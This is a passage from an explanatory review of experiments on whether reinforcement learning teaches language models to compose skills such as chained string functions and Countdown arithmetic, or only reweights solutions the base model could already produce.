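- *Non-local dependencies.* The model builds a structure in separate branches and later has to retrieve and merge the results. All the models were close to perfect on the single operations, but the one trained only on those soon fell to near-zero accuracy as the problems grew. Training on whole problems worked much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

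In the other direction, training on sequences largely preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to compounding errors and a shift in the situations a model faces. After ten operations, a model working from its own earlier results may reach a state that never occurs in single-operation training.

Compounding errors alone can turn a small difference between near-perfect single-step scores into a large difference on long problems. If errors are independent, a model that gets each operation right 99% of the time completes thirty operations without error 74% of the time, but at 95% this falls to 21%.

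Combining steps also adds difficulty in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. In its example, the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7. The combined problem calls this sum X, replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X.

OpenMath-Reasoning-1.5B was tested on competition-style problems and on paired versions. It solved 81.5% of the original problems on all eight attempts, so its average accuracy was at least that high. If it solved both halves of a pair independently at that rate, pairing would lower its accuracy by at most 15 percentage points, but the actual drop was 19.7. JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, dropped 15.4 points, when independent solving would account for at most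 10. If the halves of the pairs were about as hard as the original problems, joining two problems lowers these models' accuracy more than their mistakes on each half can explain, even after reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues then used paired problems for training. Base models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 2.2 to 3.4 points higher on average across six benchmarks when trained on pairs than when trained on the same number of original problems. The gain was 11.5 points for a 30-billion-parameter model, but that model scored lower than the 14-billion model after ordinary training, so a weak comparison run may account for much of the gain. Training the 4-billion model on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised its score further, to 36.4%, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training.

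This is useful evidence about training data, but it doesn't show that the models learned to combine skills. After about 50 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model was solving more than half of the ordinary problems on every attempt, and problems solved every time produce no update. Pairing these problems makes them hard enough to learn from again. It also makes the final reward depend on an intermediate answer, which gives some of the benefit of a process reward. Xu and colleagues discuss this last effect and better combination of skills as possible causes.

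### Could the base model have found the combinations?

The base model may still be able to produce an unseen combination. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving each model up to 1,024 attempts at 256 problems of each length. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On longer problems, it fell further behind. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 percentage points after one attempt and by about 25 points after 1,024.

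A lead of 25 points means that, of the 256 problems, the trained model solved at least 64 that the base model did not. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because each answer is an exact string. This is clearer evidence than most results on public benchmarks, where researchers don't control what the base model has already learned.

Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide such gains. If the base model can already solve most questions occasionally, its average score catches up with the trained model's at large k, even if training has made a few harder questions solvable. They call this the "reranking illusion". It could explain why a trained model's lead shrinks as k grows, but not why some trained models end up solving fewer questions than their base models.

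A lead that widens up to 1,024 attempts doesn't show that the base model's success rate is zero. Suppose one model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average and another once in 100,000. The gap between their chances of at least one success is about 1 percentage point after one attempt, 99 points after 1,000 and close to zero after a million. The result shows that the base model can't reliably solve the problems within about a thousand samples, which is how Yuan and colleagues intended it.

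The Countdown study comes closer to counting the combinations themselves. Park and colleagues call a solution's arrangement of operations, with the numbers replaced by letters, a "pattern". They removed all training puzzles built from A/B + C and from 14 related patterns, then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They gave the base and trained models 1,024 attempts at every test puzzle and allowed longer responses than in training. The total token budget per puzzle was 512 times what training allowed.

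Each pattern had ten test puzzles, so each model made 10,240 attempts per pattern. The table shows how often the models used a removed pattern correctly on the puzzles designed for it.

| Removed pattern | Base model | After training without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |
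| All 15 patterns | 513 | 30,934 |

Overall, correct use of the removed patterns rose from 0.3% of attempts to 20%. For A/B + C, the base model's rate was already 1.2%. If that rate was similar across the ten puzzles, the base model would almost certainly solve each one within 1,024 attempts, so training made this pattern reliable without enabling the model to solve new puzzles. For the three patterns with no correct uses, the base model's average rate was probably below 0.03%. Solutions using those patterns are more likely to be outside its practical reach, although a puzzle can sometimes be solved with a different pattern.

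The base model could write all the removed patterns, but it seldom used them where they would help. It used A/B + C 1,335 times across the whole test set, and fewer than one in ten of those uses were correct solutions to the intended puzzles. After training, nearly 99% were. Park and colleagues also found that the base models' overall accuracy was not far from that of random guessing. If the base model found its 127 solutions by trying expressions until one worked, those solutions show that it could produce the answer, but not that it had the skill to find it.

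The other three experiments provide less evidence about what the base model could solve with more attempts. In Kong and colleagues' study, the starting model's 4.8% average could mean that it solved every four-step problem occasionally or a few of them every time. Xu and colleagues' main comparison and He and colleagues' comparison of training data also use average accuracy, so neither can show that the base model would have failed with more attempts.

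Most long responses have a negligible probability both before and after training, so none of these results depends on whether one exact response did. At the token level, the designs favour the claim that training promotes only tokens that were already likely, because Yuan and colleagues taught their model every function beforehand and the Countdown base model could already write every removed pattern. But accuracy on single steps doesn't measure token probabilities. For example, a response that starts by ignoring one of the functions may go wrong at a token where the correct alternative was rare.

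Yuan and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a more direct form of filtering. The model repeatedly solved two-function problems, and they fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. If reinforcement learning only filtered the model's responses, this method should do about as well. It reached 15% on two-function problems and at most 2.6% on three-function problems, while reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%.

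The gap is evidence against simple filtering as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The two methods used different learning rates, and the filtering method collected new responses once per round instead of at every update. The filtering method also learned nothing from wrong responses, and Peng and colleagues' experiments with training on wrong responses alone showed that learning from them can matter a great deal.

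### Was the ability to combine steps already there?

A model may be able to perform every step and to combine steps in general, but not combine them on a particular kind of problem. Training might then bring out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one.

In the string experiment, fine-tuning may have taught the model to stop after one function, and reinforcement learning may then have undone that. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function. On three-function problems, the fine-tuned model ignored the composition more than half the time and misunderstood its structure in over 35% of cases. Yet an instruction-tuned model trained on a great deal of code had probably already encountered nested functions.

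One could test this by giving the original Llama model the definitions of three functions and asking it to apply them in order. If it did well, it had already learned how to nest functions in earlier training, and reinforcement learning connected that knowledge to the newly learned functions. A poor result would strengthen the case for a new ability.

After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the composition. It solved 28% of the three-function problems, and its most common failure was to follow the structure correctly but apply a function wrongly. So the training changed how the model approached the whole problem, not just how accurately it carried out single steps, though it might have restored an approach the model had learned earlier.

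Whatever the model learned also transferred to Countdown. Yuan and colleagues first taught a version of the model the basics of Countdown and then trained it to combine string functions. It solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with about 17% without the string training and 20% after training on single string functions. A model trained to combine string functions but not taught the basics of Countdown failed completely. The transfer suggests that the training affected a general tendency to combine steps, which different tasks can share because they use the same parameters. The training could have created that tendency or restored it.

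Reinforcement learning also depended on the model already having some ability to combine two functions, even if it rarely used that ability. Yuan and colleagues discarded any problem on which all 16 responses were wrong, so the model could learn only from pairs of functions that it sometimes combined correctly.

*Select and Improve* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without composed examples in the earlier supervised training. Its problems chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so that each calculation uses the result of the one before. When supervised training included examples with two calculations, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five brought large improvements. When supervised training included no composed examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do the separate calculations.

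The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the success rate at the start of training. Llama sometimes solved two-function problems, so it received rewards. A model that has never seen a composed problem and is trained on problems with three to five parts may receive almost none. Training the second model on two-part problems first and measuring its initial success rate could test this explanation.

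Kong and colleagues' theory has the same requirement. It concerns a local event, such as passing an earlier result to the right later step. Let p be the probability that the current model's response contains the event, a the success rate with it and b the success rate without it. Among correct responses, the event's share exceeds p by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The increase is positive when the event makes success more likely, but zero when p is zero. If p is 1%, a is 50% and b is 5%, the event occurs in 9.2% of correct responses, about nine times its original share.

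This is the same reweighting by success that the exponential tilt applies to whole responses, but here it acts on a part that can occur in many solutions. The current model must sometimes produce that part, but by then it may differ greatly from the base model. Repeatedly reweighting parts can therefore lead to complete solutions that the base model would almost never write, even though each update relies only on what the current model already does.

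With public models, it is unclear whether the pretraining data already contained similar combinations. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) use an artificial rewriting grammar so that they know the whole pretraining distribution. As their title indicates, they conclude that RL builds new strategies. Unlike experiments on Llama or Qwen, this kind of design can rule out the explanation that RL brought back a combination from pretraining.

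### What counts as new

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They cite research on human learning that treats composed skills as skills in their own right. Long multiplication, for example, consists of single-digit multiplications and additions, but a child who can do both still has to learn it.

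There is also a practical argument for this verdict. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts is of no practical use. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 36%, the trained model does something the base model effectively did not. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise separates having the parts from being able to assemble them, and concludes that pure reweighting cannot explain every gain from reinforcement learning.

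The other verdict is that the same result is amplification. The model knew the functions or the arithmetic before reinforcement learning and could sometimes combine two steps, and training made it do so more often. The best support for this view comes from *Select and Improve*, where reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to combine calculations but did not create one. In practice, this view implies that developers need to supply the parts, and some examples of combining them, before reinforcement learning can help.

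The two sides disagree about some facts that experiments can settle, including whether the general ability to combine steps existed before training and how often reinforcement learning can produce combinations when the starting model almost never produces any. The test with the original Llama model would address the first question. Another question is how far the gains extend. Accuracy in the string task fell from 64% on two functions to 15% on four, so the results don't support the idea that a model trained on pairs can handle chains of any length.

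Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. In the twenty-step example, both sides can accept that each step was already likely, that the base model solved the whole problem once in a million attempts, and that the trained model solves it 36% of the time. They would still disagree about whether to call the result new. Park and colleagues avoid this question and study how models learn to combine skills, and in what order.

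Both definitions give awkward results if applied strictly. If new means "not solved within 1,000 attempts before training", a tilt alone can produce a new capability by making rare successes more common, without teaching the model to combine anything. If amplification covers any solution whose steps were already likely under the base model, it also covers a proof of an open mathematical problem, provided each line was a plausible continuation of the one before.
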